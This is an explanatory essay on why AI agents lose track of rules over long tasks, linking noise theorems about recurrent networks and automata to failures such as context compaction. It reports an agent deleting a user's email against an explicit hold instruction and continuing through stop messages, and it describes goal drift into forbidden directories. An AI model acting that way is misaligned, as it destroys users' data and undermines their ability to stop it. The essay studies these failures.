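# Noise, state drift and reliable rule-following over long agent horizons

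## What it takes to keep a rule over a long task

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, such as reading a file, running a command and using the result to choose the next action. Agents now work on single tasks for hours or days, and they must still follow at the end the rules their users gave them at the start. Keeping a rule that long is partly an old problem in the theory of computation, which is how an unreliable machine can preserve a single fact. The rest of the problem is specific to language models, which may break a rule even when it is in their context.

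Suppose a user tells an agent at step 0 to ask before deleting anything, and the agent then spends 10,000 steps tidying a company's file store. At step 9,200 it runs short of disk space and finds a folder of old backups. To follow the rule, it must ask before deleting them, even though nobody has mentioned deletion since step 0.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, ran into this problem in practice in February 2026. Yue had given OpenClaw, an open-source agent, access to her email and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Fortune (2026) reported that the workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real inbox the agent deleted the mail. In a post reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, Yue wrote that the real inbox was so big that the software had to condense the conversation to make room, and lost the instruction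 in the process.

### A marble in a well

An agent following a rule can be pictured as a marble on a table with two marks, two metres apart. A marble at the left mark means "ask first", and one at the right mark means "go ahead". Something jolts the table at every step.

The *state* of a system is everything it carries from one step to the next that can affect what it does later. For the marble, that is its position. The rule is a *discrete commitment*, meaning a rule, constraint or task fact that has one of finitely many values and must keep that value until somebody deliberately changes it. The jolts are *noise*, which is random disturbance of the state at each step. We read the commitment from which side of the midpoint the marble is on. The *margin* is how far the state can move before it reads as a different commitment, which here is one metre.

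Suppose first that the marble lies on a flat track, and that each jolt shifts it by about a centimetre, left or right at random:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t$$

The jolts partly cancel, so the typical displacement grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps it is 100 centimetres, which is the whole margin, and about one marble in six lies on the wrong side. If the track is tilted very slightly, each jolt carries the marble an extra tenth of a millimetre to the right. This push is a hundredth of the size of the random jolts, but it never cancels, so over 10,000 steps it alone adds up to 100 centimetres. Both movements are examples of *drift*, which is the gradual movement of the state (or of behaviour) away from what the commitment requires, whether random or in one direction.

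Next, dig a well at each mark. Say the slope takes away half of the marble's displacement from the bottom, $c$, before each new jolt:

$$x_{t+1} = c + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_t - c) + v_t$$

With the same one-centimetre jolts, the marble's typical displacement settles at about 1.2 centimetres, whether measured at step 100 or step 10,000. The tilt now shifts the marble by a fifth of a millimetre in total. The bottom of the well is an *attractor*, a state the system returns to after a small disturbance. Its *basin* is the set of states from which the system returns to it. *Restoration* is any operation that removes accumulated error by moving a disturbed state back to a valid one.

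These are standard ideas in attractor theory, which neuroscientists use to explain how a brain holds something in mind. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, draw the same contrast between separate attractors, which keep erasing noise, and a continuous line of stable states, along which errors accumulate. Separate attractors do have a drawback when the thing to remember is continuous. Panichello, DePasquale and colleagues (2019), in *Error-correcting dynamics in visual working memory*, fitted such models to data from people and monkeys remembering colours. In their account, the attractors counteract random error but pull each remembered colour towards a few favoured ones. (They call that pull "drift", nearly the reverse of the meaning above.) A two-valued rule avoids this problem because it has no values between "ask first" and "go ahead".

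A well's serious weakness is that its slopes push the marble towards the nearest bottom, whichever that is. If a single jolt throws the marble over the ridge, the other well holds it just as firmly, and restoration now keeps it at the wrong answer. The risk of this depends on the kind of noise. *Bounded noise* never exceeds a fixed size, and if that size is small enough, the marble never gets out. *Wide-support noise* can occasionally move the state anywhere in a large region. Bell-curve (Gaussian) noise is an example, since huge jolts are very rare but possible. How long the marble then stays in place depends on the well, and *Controlling brain dynamics*, a modelling paper on working memory, measures stability by the well's depth.

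The *horizon* of a system is the number of steps it completes without error at a stated probability, which is 50% unless another is given. An agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps therefore breaks its rule at least once in half of its 10,000-step tasks.

### Holding one bit for ever

A finite automaton is about the simplest machine that can keep to a rule. It has a finite list of states, including a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for every pair of current state and input symbol. Some states are marked as accepting. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if it finishes in an accepting state. In this branch of theory, a *language* is a set of strings, and it is *regular* if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

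Two tiny regular languages are enough for most purposes. Both come from Maass and Sontag's *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*.

An automaton needs three states to check whether a string begins with 0: *start*, *yes* and *no*. A first symbol of 0 moves it from *start* to *yes*, and a 1 moves it to *no*. Later symbols don't change the state, so the automaton has to hold one bit until the string ends. Checking whether a string ends with 0 takes only two states, one for "the last symbol was 0" and one for everything else, and each new symbol sets the state regardless of what it was before.

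If an error puts each automaton in the wrong state halfway through a string, the one for "ends with 0" recovers at the next symbol, which sets its state regardless of what came before. The one for "begins with 0" stays wrong permanently, because no later symbol carries any information about the first.

The agent with the backups has the "begins with 0" problem. Let the first symbol be 0 if the user gave the rule and 1 if not. The symbols after it are file listings, command outputs and error messages, and none of them bears on whether the user gave the rule. Yet the right action at step 9,200 depends on that first symbol. (A real user may also lift the rule partway through, or restate it. Either adds a symbol that sets the state again, and between two such symbols the problem is unchanged.)

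Agents also have to keep track of facts that are supposed to change, such as how many folders they have finished. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) studies the general problem, called *state tracking*, in which a system must track a value from a finite set as each input updates it by a fixed transition rule. Keeping a rule is the special case in which nearly every input leaves the value unchanged.

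### State as numbers and state as text

A recurrent neural network does an automaton's job with a list of numbers. In Maass and Sontag's version, one step is

$$x_{t+1} = \sigma(W x_t + h + u_t c + v_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, a list of $n$ numbers between −1 and 1, and $u_t$ is the input symbol. The weights $W$, $h$ and $c$ stay fixed, $v_t$ is the noise, and $\sigma$ is a function that squashes each result back into range. The network can only store information about the first symbol in those $n$ numbers, and by step 9,200 they have gone through 9,200 rounds of multiplying, adding noise and squashing.

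A noisy network cannot guarantee the right answer every time, so Maass and Sontag require only that, for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, it accept each string in the language with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$ and each string outside it with probability at most $\tfrac{1}{2} - \varepsilon$. The same $\varepsilon$ must hold for strings of every length, so a network that does well up to a million symbols and then falls to chance does not recognise the language. Maass and Orponen proved in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that even the smallest analog noise limits such networks to what finite automata can do, which makes finite automata a fair standard of comparison.

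Whether a recurrent network has anything like wells depends on how it updates its state. An *affine recurrence* multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a vector, both of which depend only on the input. Several fast modern sequence models, including Mamba, have this form. In other networks, the update also depends on the current state, much as the slope under a marble depends on where the marble is.

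A language-model agent differs in that most of its state is text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software puts the instructions, available tools and user's request into a prompt and converts it into tokens, whole numbers that stand for pieces of text. The model, whose weights stay fixed throughout the task, gives a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one (this is *sampling*), adds it, and repeats. The finished output is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, such as a shell command. If it is a tool call, the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Codex sends the entire prompt each time, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

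This growing text, together with any notes the agent keeps, is its *written record*. The model uses this record through *attention*. To compute each new token, it mixes information from the earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. As long as the text stays whole, the tokens of "ask before deleting anything" are the same at step 9,200 as at step 0. Sampling adds randomness to the choice of new tokens but doesn't change those already in the record.

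The full text eventually stops fitting, though. Every model has a *context window*, a maximum number of tokens for one call, and 10,000 steps of command output will usually exceed it. Agents commonly handle this with *compaction*, which replaces a long written record with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that compaction can lose details whose importance only shows later. A rule about deletion is likely to be one of them if nothing has come up for deletion in 5,000 steps. Agents can also save notes to a file outside the window and load them again later. Codex's newer compaction returns an encrypted item along with the readable ones, which according to Bolin preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. Because the item is encrypted, a user can't check whether it contains the rule.

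### Four ways to lose the backups

If the backups are gone and the agent never asked, at least four things could have gone wrong, and the missing folder looks the same in every case.

The failure may be one of *storing*, where the rule is missing from the agent's state. A compaction may have dropped it, or the agent may never have loaded it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) distinguishes a failure to load an instruction at the start of a session from the gradual weakening of one that did load.

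In a failure of *reading*, the rule is still in the record but has too little effect on the computation at step 9,200. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gives this as the main reason prohibitions lapse, since by turn 25 a rule from turn 2 competes for attention with 23 turns of later text. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) groups failures of storing and reading under "catastrophic forgetting", which covers both an instruction such as "never modify production" that scrolls out of the context and one that recent events overshadow. Separating the two is useful because a larger context window prevents the scrolling but could easily make the overshadowing worse.

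A model can also take in a rule but fail to *apply* it to the action at hand. For example, a model told not to delete files may not consider whether that rule covers overwriting a file or running a clean-up script whose ninth line empties a directory. *Mem2ActBench* (2026), a test for agents with external memory, labels evidence that the agent retrieved but did not use separately from evidence that it never retrieved.

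Finally, the agent may have the rule, recognise that it covers the backups, and delete them anyway because the job needs the disk space. This is a failure of *choosing to obey*, a term that means only that the rule and the forbidden action appear side by side in the model's output, without implying that the model has a will. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) can detect this failure. It puts a rule in a simulated company's documents and sets a task that the agent can complete only by breaking it. Code then checks whether the text of the rule appeared on the agent's screen, and the server's logs show whether the protected item changed. For a sample of runs, a second model also reads the transcript to see whether the agent wrote the rule down before it acted.

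Yue's case shows why such checks are necessary. Yue put the loss down to compaction, a storing failure. But the blog essay *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when she asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it answered "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". This answer is poor evidence of disobedience, because her question put the rule back into the record, and a model that had lost the rule entirely could have given the same reply. The screenshots also show the agent carrying on through three messages, only minutes old, telling it to stop. Unless those messages failed to reach the model while it was working, losing the original instruction cannot be the whole explanation.

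### Three views of why long tasks go wrong

The *noise view* is that random disturbance at each step gradually erases the difference between an agent that received the rule and one that did not, until their states are indistinguishable. Theorems like those Maass and Sontag proved support this view.

The *correction view* is that errors accumulate only because nothing removes them, and that a system with the right error correction could keep following the rule for as long as needed. Chung and colleagues argue along these lines that error control matters as much as what a network could compute in principle.

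On the *dropped-rule view*, the agent departs from a rule that is still intact in the record. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, study *goal drift*, an agent's departure over time from the goal it was instructed to pursue. In their example, a coding agent at first keeps to the files it may edit, then gradually moves into forbidden directories.

The noise and correction views disagree mostly about whether a jolt can ever exceed the margin, how often that happens, and whether anything pushes the state back in the direction that matters. A track with raised sides, for example, corrects a marble's sideways position but not its position along the track, which is where the commitment lies. The timing of failures also helps show which conditions hold. A marble in a well that only a rare giant jolt can dislodge runs the same small risk at step 9,200 as at step 100, whereas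 on a flat track the risk is close to nil at first and then climbs.

For agents, we first have to decide what counts as the state. If it includes the written record, the words from step 0 do not fade while they remain in the context window, so a defender of the noise view has to show where the noise enters. The dropped-rule view depends on whether the rule was still in the record, and still readable by the model, when the agent broke it. Reminding the agent of its rule halfway through should help somewhat under all three views, so a reminder that works is weak evidence for any of them.

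## The case that noise limits how long a rule can be held

The theorems behind the noise view concern a kind of network that, without noise, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved this in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* for networks in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the units' values and the input, then clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. The weights are fractions and the arithmetic is exact. They also proved that a single network of about 1,000 units can run any program.

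The network stores its unlimited memory in the digits of individual activation values. Siegelmann and Sontag encode a stack of bits (a list where only the top item is accessible) as a fraction in base 4, using the digit 1 for a zero and the digit 3 for a one. To add a bit, the network divides the fraction by 4 and adds ¼ or ¾, which moves every older bit one place to the right. To remove a bit, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts the leading digit.

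This depends heavily on exact arithmetic. A bit with 50 others on top of it is in the 51st digit, so flipping it changes the unit's value by only about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. Each removal also multiplies any existing error by 4, so an error of one part in a trillion grows to the size of a whole digit after about 20 removals. Siegelmann (1998) shows that, in general, the result up to step $q$ depends only on a number of leading bits proportional to $q$, so the network has to store its numbers more precisely the longer it runs.

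Other theorists have proved that recurrent networks can do no more than finite automata. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026), in *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, trace the conflict to the arithmetic each side assumes. If the numbers in a network can take only finitely many values, the network has finitely many states. Nowak and colleagues also show that one design, a relative of Mamba, cannot count modulo an even number in floating-point arithmetic but can with unsigned integers.

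Unlike noise, rounding always gives the same result for the same input, so a network with rounded numbers can in principle hold one bit forever. The effect of noise needs a separate analysis.

### Noise of any size leaves a finite automaton

Maass and Orponen generalized that analysis. Their system resembles a finite automaton, but its states are lists of numbers from a bounded set. After each transition, noise disturbs the new state. The *noise kernel* $Z$ describes this noise, with $Z(p, B)$ the probability that it moves the state $p$ into the set $B$. Gaussian noise can produce any state after any input, which makes perfect reliability impossible, so the system must again only give the right answer with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

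They require only that the noise's density be *piecewise uniformly continuous*. This means we can divide the state set into finitely many pieces so that two nearby destinations in the same piece have nearly equal probability density. The distance that counts as nearby must be the same for every starting state. Gaussian noise and bounded noise with a smooth density both satisfy this condition. It sets no minimum size, so even noise of one part in a billion can qualify.

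Maass and Orponen proved that, under this condition, the system can recognise only regular languages, even if it has unlimited running time and weights with infinitely many digits.

Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann (2018), in *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, give a short argument that noise can reduce a system to a finite automaton. Suppose the system reads either string $u$ or string $v$, and each leaves it with a probability distribution over states. Whatever the system reads next, the same processing and the same kind of noise act on both distributions, which can never move them further apart. If they are already close enough, no continuation can lead to a reliable "accept" after $u$ and a reliable "reject" after $v$, so the system treats $u$ and $v$ as the same past. Noise blurs the distributions so much that they all fall into a finite number of groups, each containing only distributions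 that are this close together. The system can therefore distinguish only finitely many pasts, which makes it equivalent to a finite automaton.

Noise that moves the state a long way can do less harm than noise that moves it a short way. Maass and Orponen illustrate this with a unit whose value lies between −1 and 1. Noise that sends every value $x$ to within a small distance of $-x$ can move it almost the whole width of the range. Yet it does less damage than noise that moves $x$ to an arbitrary point within ten times that distance of where it was. If noise sent $x$ exactly to $-x$ at every step, we could still work out the starting value from the current value and the number of steps.

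Michael Casey had published a similar theorem in 1996 for bounded noise and perfect reliability, but Maass and Orponen found an error in the proof. Casey had argued that a compact set (here, one that is closed and bounded) can contain only finitely many separate regions that each have some width. The intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on are a counterexample, since infinitely many of them fit between 0 and 1. In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998), Casey agreed that the proof was technically incorrect and gave a new proof of the theorem.

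None of this threatens an agent's rule, because "begins with 0" is a regular language, and Maass and Orponen also proved that a network can recognise any regular language if the noise has a small enough bound. Noise without such a bound does threaten the rule.

### The first symbol under wide-support noise

Maass and Sontag studied that case using the recurrent network introduced earlier, in which the noise enters before the squashing function $\sigma$.

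Their wide-support condition requires that one jolt can take the network from any state to any part of a fixed target region in the state set. Specifically, wherever the network is before the jolt, the noise must have a density of at least $c_0$ at every displacement that would carry it into the region, where $c_0 > 0$ is a constant that can be as small as you like. Gaussian noise meets the condition because its density is positive everywhere and the network's values before the jolt stay within a bounded range.

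Write $U$ for the set of input symbols and $U^*$ for the set of all strings made from them. Maass and Sontag proved that a network with such noise can recognise a language $L$ if and only if

$$L = E_1 \cup U^* E_2,$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are finite sets of strings. A string belongs to $L$ if it is on the finite list $E_1$, or if it ends with one of the strings in $E_2$. For "ends with 0", $E_1$ is empty and $E_2$ contains only the string 0.

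The language of strings that begin with 0 does not fit this form. Suppose it did, and let $w$ be a string longer than any in $E_1$ or $E_2$. The string $0w$ begins with 0, so it belongs to the language. It is too long to be in $E_1$, so it must end with some string in $E_2$. That ending lies entirely inside $w$, so $1w$ has the same ending and must also belong to the language, which is a contradiction because $1w$ begins with 1.

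The same argument rules out checking whether a string contains an even number of 1s, because changing the first symbol always changes the answer. More generally, it rules out keeping a commitment over strings of every length when an early symbol sets it and later symbols do not repeat it.

Maass and Sontag stress that no number of units or choice of weights lets a designer avoid this limit, even if the designer also chooses the parameters of the Gaussian noise on each unit. Giving the network extra steps between input symbols does not help either, because these steps count as blank inputs in the model and the noise acts during them too.

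Maass and Sontag also show how to build, for any language of the permitted form, a network that recognises it with any reliability short of certainty. The network passes each incoming symbol down a line of $d$ layers, so that the last $d$ symbols are always available. Its weights are so large that the noise seldom changes what a unit passes on. An engineer who knows that no task will exceed 10,000 steps can therefore build a network that holds the first symbol for that long. But the theorem rules out a single network that does this for tasks of every length.

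### Why the past fades

The proof turns on a condition that Doeblin, a mathematician who studied random processes, published in 1937. Fix an input symbol, and let $K(x, A)$ be the probability that a network in state $x$ lands in the set $A$ after reading it. *Doeblin's condition* holds with constant $c > 0$ if there is a probability distribution $p$ such that

$$K(x, A) \ge c\, p(A) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and every set } A.$$

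The distribution $p$ must be the same for every $x$. Noise with wide support guarantees this. Maass and Sontag compute a suitable $c$ by multiplying the density floor $c_0$ by the volume of the target region, measured before squashing.

Because of this inequality, we can split each step into two cases:

$$K(x, \cdot) = c\, p + (1 - c)\, R(x, \cdot).$$

Here $R$ is what remains of $K$ after removing the shared part, rescaled to be a probability distribution. Each step is then like tossing a coin that comes up heads with probability $c$. On heads, the next state is drawn from $p$, regardless of the current state. On tails, it is drawn from $R$ and may depend on the current state. A single head erases everything the state carried about the past. Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Doeblin Curves*, express the same idea through copies of a system, one started in each possible state. The largest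 possible $c$ is the highest probability with which all the copies can be made to land in the same state after one step.

Now run two copies of the network on the same inputs, one that began with 0 and one that began with 1. Measure the distance between their state distributions as the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of states. The distance is at most 1 at the start. At each step the shared part $c\,p$ cancels, so the distance shrinks at least by a factor of $1 - c$. This shrinking is *contraction*. Maass and Sontag cite it as a "folk" fact without proving it, and *Bellman Conformal Inference* (2024), which is about forecasting, writes out a proof along these lines. After $r$ steps the distance is at most

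$$(1 - c)^r.$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.25$, so that the network must be right at least 75% of the time, and choose $r$ large enough that $(1-c)^r$ is below $2\varepsilon = 0.5$. Let $w$ be any string of $r$ symbols that the network accepts with probability at least 0.75. Putting other symbols in front of $w$ changes the acceptance probability by less than 0.5, so it stays above 0.25. But a network that recognises a language never has an acceptance probability strictly between 0.25 and 0.75, so the probability must still be at least 0.75, and the network accepts $w$ whatever came before it. The same reasoning works for strings it rejects, so when an input is longer than $r$ symbols, only the last $r$ can affect the answer.

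With $c = 0.01$, this happens at $r = 69$. With $c = 0.000001$, it takes about 693,000 steps.

Requiring the network to be right 99% of the time lowers these numbers a great deal. The condition becomes $(1-c)^r < 0.98$, which gives 3 steps for $c = 0.01$ and about 20,200 for $c = 0.000001$. The agent with the backups, which has to keep a rule for about 10,000 steps, can be 99% reliable only if $c$ is at most about two in a million.

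### How tight the limit is

So the practical force of the theorem depends on $c$, and $c$ depends on how the noise compares with the network's weights. A single unit shows how steep the dependence is. Let its state lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$x_{t+1} = \sigma(w x_t + v_t)$$

with Gaussian noise. Before the jolt, the two extreme states are at $-w$ and $w$, and the largest possible $c$ is the overlap between two bell curves centred there. That overlap equals the probability that a jolt exceeds $w$ in either direction.

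| $w$, in standard deviations of the noise | $c$ | Steps after which 75% reliability is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 2.576 | 0.01 | 69 |
| 4.892 | 0.000001 | about 693,000 |
| 10 | $1.5 \times 10^{-23}$ | about $4.5 \times 10^{22}$ |

Cutting the noise by a little less than half raises the limit ten-thousandfold. With noise at a tenth of $w$, the limit still exists and the first symbol must still provably fade, but no real task will run for $10^{22}$ steps. It would also be hard to show that real noise follows the assumed distribution that far into the tail, because nobody will observe a jolt of that size.

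A high limit, on the other hand, does not mean that a network will hold anything for long. Consider a unit that halves its state at every step, clips it to the same range, and has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01:

$$x_{t+1} = \tfrac12 x_t + v_t$$

The two extreme states are 50 standard deviations from the midpoint after halving, so $c$ is about $2 \times 10^{-545}$ and the theorem permits more than $10^{544}$ steps of memory. In fact the unit loses the bit almost at once. If it starts at 1 or −1, then eight steps later the two possible averages are only 0.004 above and below zero, while the accumulated noise has a spread of about 0.012. No readout can still tell the two starts apart 75% of the time. The halving did this, by shrinking the difference until ordinary noise could cover it. (The marble's well also halves displacements, but it measures them from the bottom of whichever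 well the marble is in, so the marble stays on its own side. This unit has only one well, at zero.)

The constant can also mislead in large networks. Suppose ten separate units each have $c = 0.01$. For one jolt to reset all ten, ten unlikely events must coincide, so the constant for the whole network is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$, and the formula allows about $7 \times 10^{19}$ steps. But the units can lose their pasts at different times. Each has its own coin, and after about 270 steps the chance that every coin has come up heads at least once passes one half. By then the network can no longer meet the 75% standard, even if all ten units started with a copy of the same bit. For a network with thousands of units, a limit based on the overall constant may be too high by many orders of magnitude.

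Maass and Sontag's theorem therefore gives only an upper bound on memory. It also requires the noise to reach everything the system carries forward. If even one bit of the state were free of noise, two copies that differed in that bit could never reach the same state, and $c$ would be zero. This is why it matters so much whether an agent's written record counts as part of its state.

### Rabin's automata and the general condition

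Michael Rabin had found the same limit 35 years earlier in machines with finitely many states. In *Probabilistic Automata* (1963), he studied automata whose table gives probabilities for the next state instead of a single next state. He had a practical reason: real circuits malfunction at random, a problem John von Neumann had already studied.

Such a machine accepts a string if its probability of finishing in an accepting state is above some threshold. Rabin saw that it matters whether that probability can come arbitrarily close to the threshold. In one two-state example, reading a 0 halves the probability of being in the accepting state, and reading a 1 halves it and then adds one half. The final probability, written in binary, is the input string in reverse. In a sense the machine loses nothing, since the first of 50 symbols is still the 50th binary digit. But that symbol changes the probability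 of acceptance by only about $10^{-15}$, and detecting that difference would take on the order of $10^{30}$ runs. With suitable thresholds, this machine defines languages that are not regular.

Rabin therefore required an *isolated cut-point*, a threshold that is at least some fixed distance from the acceptance probability of every input. This requirement plays the same role as the fixed $\varepsilon$ in the later work. Rabin proved that a probabilistic automaton with an isolated cut-point can recognise only regular languages.

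Rabin then considered what he called *actual automata*, in which every transition has a positive probability, as often happens in unreliable circuits. With an isolated cut-point, these recognise only *definite languages*, in which some fixed number of final symbols determines whether any string at least that long is accepted. These are exactly the languages in Maass and Sontag's theorem, as they acknowledge, and Rabin's proof is nearly the same as theirs. If $\Delta$ is the smallest transition probability in the machine, each step multiplies the influence of the past by at most $1 - 2\Delta$. Maass and Sontag extended the argument to neural networks, whose states form a continuum.

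In the later paper *Noisy Neural Networks and Generalizations*, Siegelmann, Roitershtein and Ben-Hur identify the mechanism these systems share as *weak ergodicity*, a condition Azaria Paz had introduced for probabilistic automata. A system is weakly ergodic if, for any input sequence, the distributions reached from any two starting points become arbitrarily close after enough steps. They proved that every such system recognises only definite languages. Such a system, they write, "forgets all its input signals, except for the most recent ones". The result holds for both discrete and continuous states, and whether or not the noise depends on the input.

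Weak ergodicity is a less demanding requirement than Doeblin's condition. Ben-Hur and colleagues illustrate this with a three-state system that jumps at every step to one of the other two states, each with probability one half. No state can be reached in one step from all three, so $c = 0$ and the coin-tossing argument fails. But any two states can both jump to the third, and the distance between two distributions still halves at every step.

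The conditions can also be met over several steps rather than in one, so even bounded noise can satisfy them. Suppose the marble is back on its flat track, now with a wall at each end, and no jolt exceeds one centimetre. A single jolt cannot carry it from the "ask first" mark to the "go ahead" mark, but a few hundred in the same direction can. Over that many steps, the marble has some chance of reaching the same places wherever it started, so Doeblin's condition holds for the whole stretch and the effect of the starting side eventually fades. Bounded noise therefore protects a commitment only if something also keeps the small jolts from adding up.

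The advantage of contraction is that it makes systems tolerant of small flaws in their own construction. Rabin proved that an actual automaton with an isolated cut-point still recognises the same language after any small enough change to its transition probabilities, and Siegelmann and colleagues extended this to all weakly ergodic systems. In these systems the effects of a slight fault fade along with everything else, which is also why they cannot hold a rule for ever.

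Rabin also concluded that to build general sequential circuits from unreliable parts, we must either organise them so that certain transitions have probability zero or consider the circuit to have broken down when one of those transitions occurs. For an agent told to ask before deleting anything, the transition to prohibit is from "ask first" to "go ahead" when the user has not lifted the rule.

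## The case that a rule can be held as long as needed

When noise is bounded, a network can rule out the forbidden transition completely. Maass and Orponen proved that for every regular language, there is a constant $\eta > 0$ and a recurrent network that recognises the language with perfect reliability under any noise that changes each unit's value by at most $\eta$ per step. This holds even if the noise depends on the state and always pushes in the most harmful direction.

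A single unit with a value between −1 and 1 shows how a network can do this. Each step triples the value, clips the result back into that range, and then adds a jolt of at most 0.5 up or down. Suppose the unit starts at 1 and every jolt pushes it down by the full 0.5. The first jolt leaves it at 0.5. Tripling gives 1.5, which clips back to 1 before the next jolt. The value therefore never falls below 0.5, no matter how many steps the unit runs.

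If the jolts can reach 0.7, the correction is incomplete. The value falls to 0.3, recovers to 0.9, falls to 0.2, recovers to 0.6 and then falls to −0.1, which counts as the other commitment. This unit can withstand repeated jolts indefinitely only if they are no larger than two-thirds.

The noise bound in the theorem can depend on the language. A network for a complicated language has to keep many states apart, so it may tolerate very little noise.

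Clipping removes the error completely because the clipped function is flat at both ends. Many networks use a sigmoid instead, a smooth S-shaped function that approaches 0 and 1 without reaching them, so their states are always slightly off. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing deterministic finite-state automata in recurrent neural networks*, blame this partly for a familiar failure, in which networks trained to imitate automata get worse on long strings. The remedy is to make the sigmoid steep enough. Consider one unit that feeds back on itself with weight $H$:

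$$x_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-H(x_t - 1/2)}}$$

With $H = 3$, a unit that starts at 1 falls to 0.52 after ten steps, and one that starts at 0 rises to 0.48, so the bit is nearly lost even without random noise. With $H = 8$, the same starting values settle at 0.979 and 0.021 and stay there. The unit has two attractors only when $H$ is above 4.

Omlin and Giles give an algorithm that sets all of a network's weights directly from an automaton's table. In the companion paper *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, they prove that the network and the automaton accept the same language. Their worst-case analysis requires stronger weights for larger networks, but almost the same weight strength worked when they built networks for random automata with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. They also found extreme automata for which the weight strength had to grow.

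### How much restoration gains

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so perfect reliability is impossible, but restoration still makes rule-following far more reliable. In the marble example, $r$ denotes the margin divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of one jolt.

On the flat track, the typical displacement after $t$ steps is $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, which reaches the margin after $r^2$ steps. If restoration is complete, the marble returns to the bottom of its current well before each jolt, so it changes sides only if a single jolt in the wrong direction exceeds the margin. The probability $p$ of such a jolt is the area in one tail of the bell curve, and the mean time to the first flip is $1/p$ steps.

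| Margin ÷ jolt ($r$) | Steps until a random walk's spread equals the margin | Flip chance per step with full restoration | Mean steps to first flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 0.00135 | about 740 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.00000029 | about 3.5 million |
| 6 | 36 | 0.000000001 | about 1 billion |

(The horizon at 50% is about 0.69 times the mean.)

Suppose the marble must be on the correct side at step 10,000 with 99% probability. The margin has to be about 233 times the size of a jolt on the flat track, but only 4.75 times with full restoration. If the task grows to a million steps, the margin on the flat track has to be ten times wider, while the margin with full restoration only has to grow from 4.75 to 5.6 times the size of a jolt.

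The reason is that for large $r$ the mean lifetime is close to

$$\sqrt{2\pi}\; r\, e^{r^2/2},$$

which grows exponentially with the *square* of the ratio. The physicist Hendrik Kramers found the same pattern in 1940 for a particle that random collisions eventually knock out of a well. The escape rate, as He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, describe it, is exponentially small in the well's depth. In a well with parabolic sides the depth grows as the square of the width, which is where $r^2$ comes from.

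Partial restoration still gives a long mean lifetime. If the slope removes only half of the displacement at each step, as in the original marble example, the accumulated spread is about 15% larger than that of a single jolt. At $r = 6$, this cuts the mean lifetime from a billion steps to about 10 million. On a flat track, the spread reaches the same margin in 36 steps.

He and Wu tested the difference in simulated neurons arranged in rings. Each ring holds a patch of activity whose position stores a value. With wells around the ring, no patch slipped in 32,000 steps at noise levels up to 0.8 in the model's units. Without wells, patches slipped in 12.0% of steps at 0.8. The result clearly shows that the wells work, but it doesn't show how long they would last, because zero slips in 32,000 independent steps is compatible with a true slip rate of up to about 1 in 10,000.

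### Reconciling the lifetimes with the noise theorem

The restored marble seems to conflict with Maass and Sontag's theorem, which says that wide-support noise must erase the first symbol. In fact the two calculations give the same number. If the marble changes sides with probability $p$ at each step, in either direction, then the probability that it is on its original side after $t$ steps is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 (1 - 2p)^t.$$

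For the restored marble, the two bell curves whose overlap gives the contraction constant $c$ are centred on the well bottoms, so $c$ is exactly $2p$. The distance between the two pasts is multiplied by exactly $1 - c$ at each step. This is the slowest shrinkage the theorem allows, so full restoration gives the longest possible memory. At $c = 0.01$, the theorem rules out 75% reliability from step 69 onwards, and the restored marble is still above 75% at step 68.

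The theorem still rules out a single machine that works for tasks of every length. But for any known length, a designer can choose a wide enough margin, and each further increase in the margin takes fewer resources per added step than the last. An agent that must keep a rule for 10,000 steps needs only a margin wide enough for that many steps.

This is a strong argument for the correction view, but it depends heavily on the tails of the noise. Suppose that about once in a million steps, something other than Gaussian noise throws the marble to a random place on the table, and half of those throws land it in the wrong well. The mean lifetime then can't exceed about two million steps, whether $r$ is 6 or 600. In a real system, rare large disturbances matter much more than everyday ones and are harder to measure.

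### Copies and votes

A designer who cannot widen the margin or reduce the noise can keep several copies of the bit. Suppose each copy flips with probability 1% per step, independently of the others, and a perfect voter takes the majority at every step and rewrites all the copies. With three copies, the bit is lost only if at least two flip in the same step:

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

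Five copies reduce the chance of failure to about 0.00001, and seven reduce it to about 0.0000003. The mean lifetime is 100 steps for a single copy and 2.9 million steps for seven.

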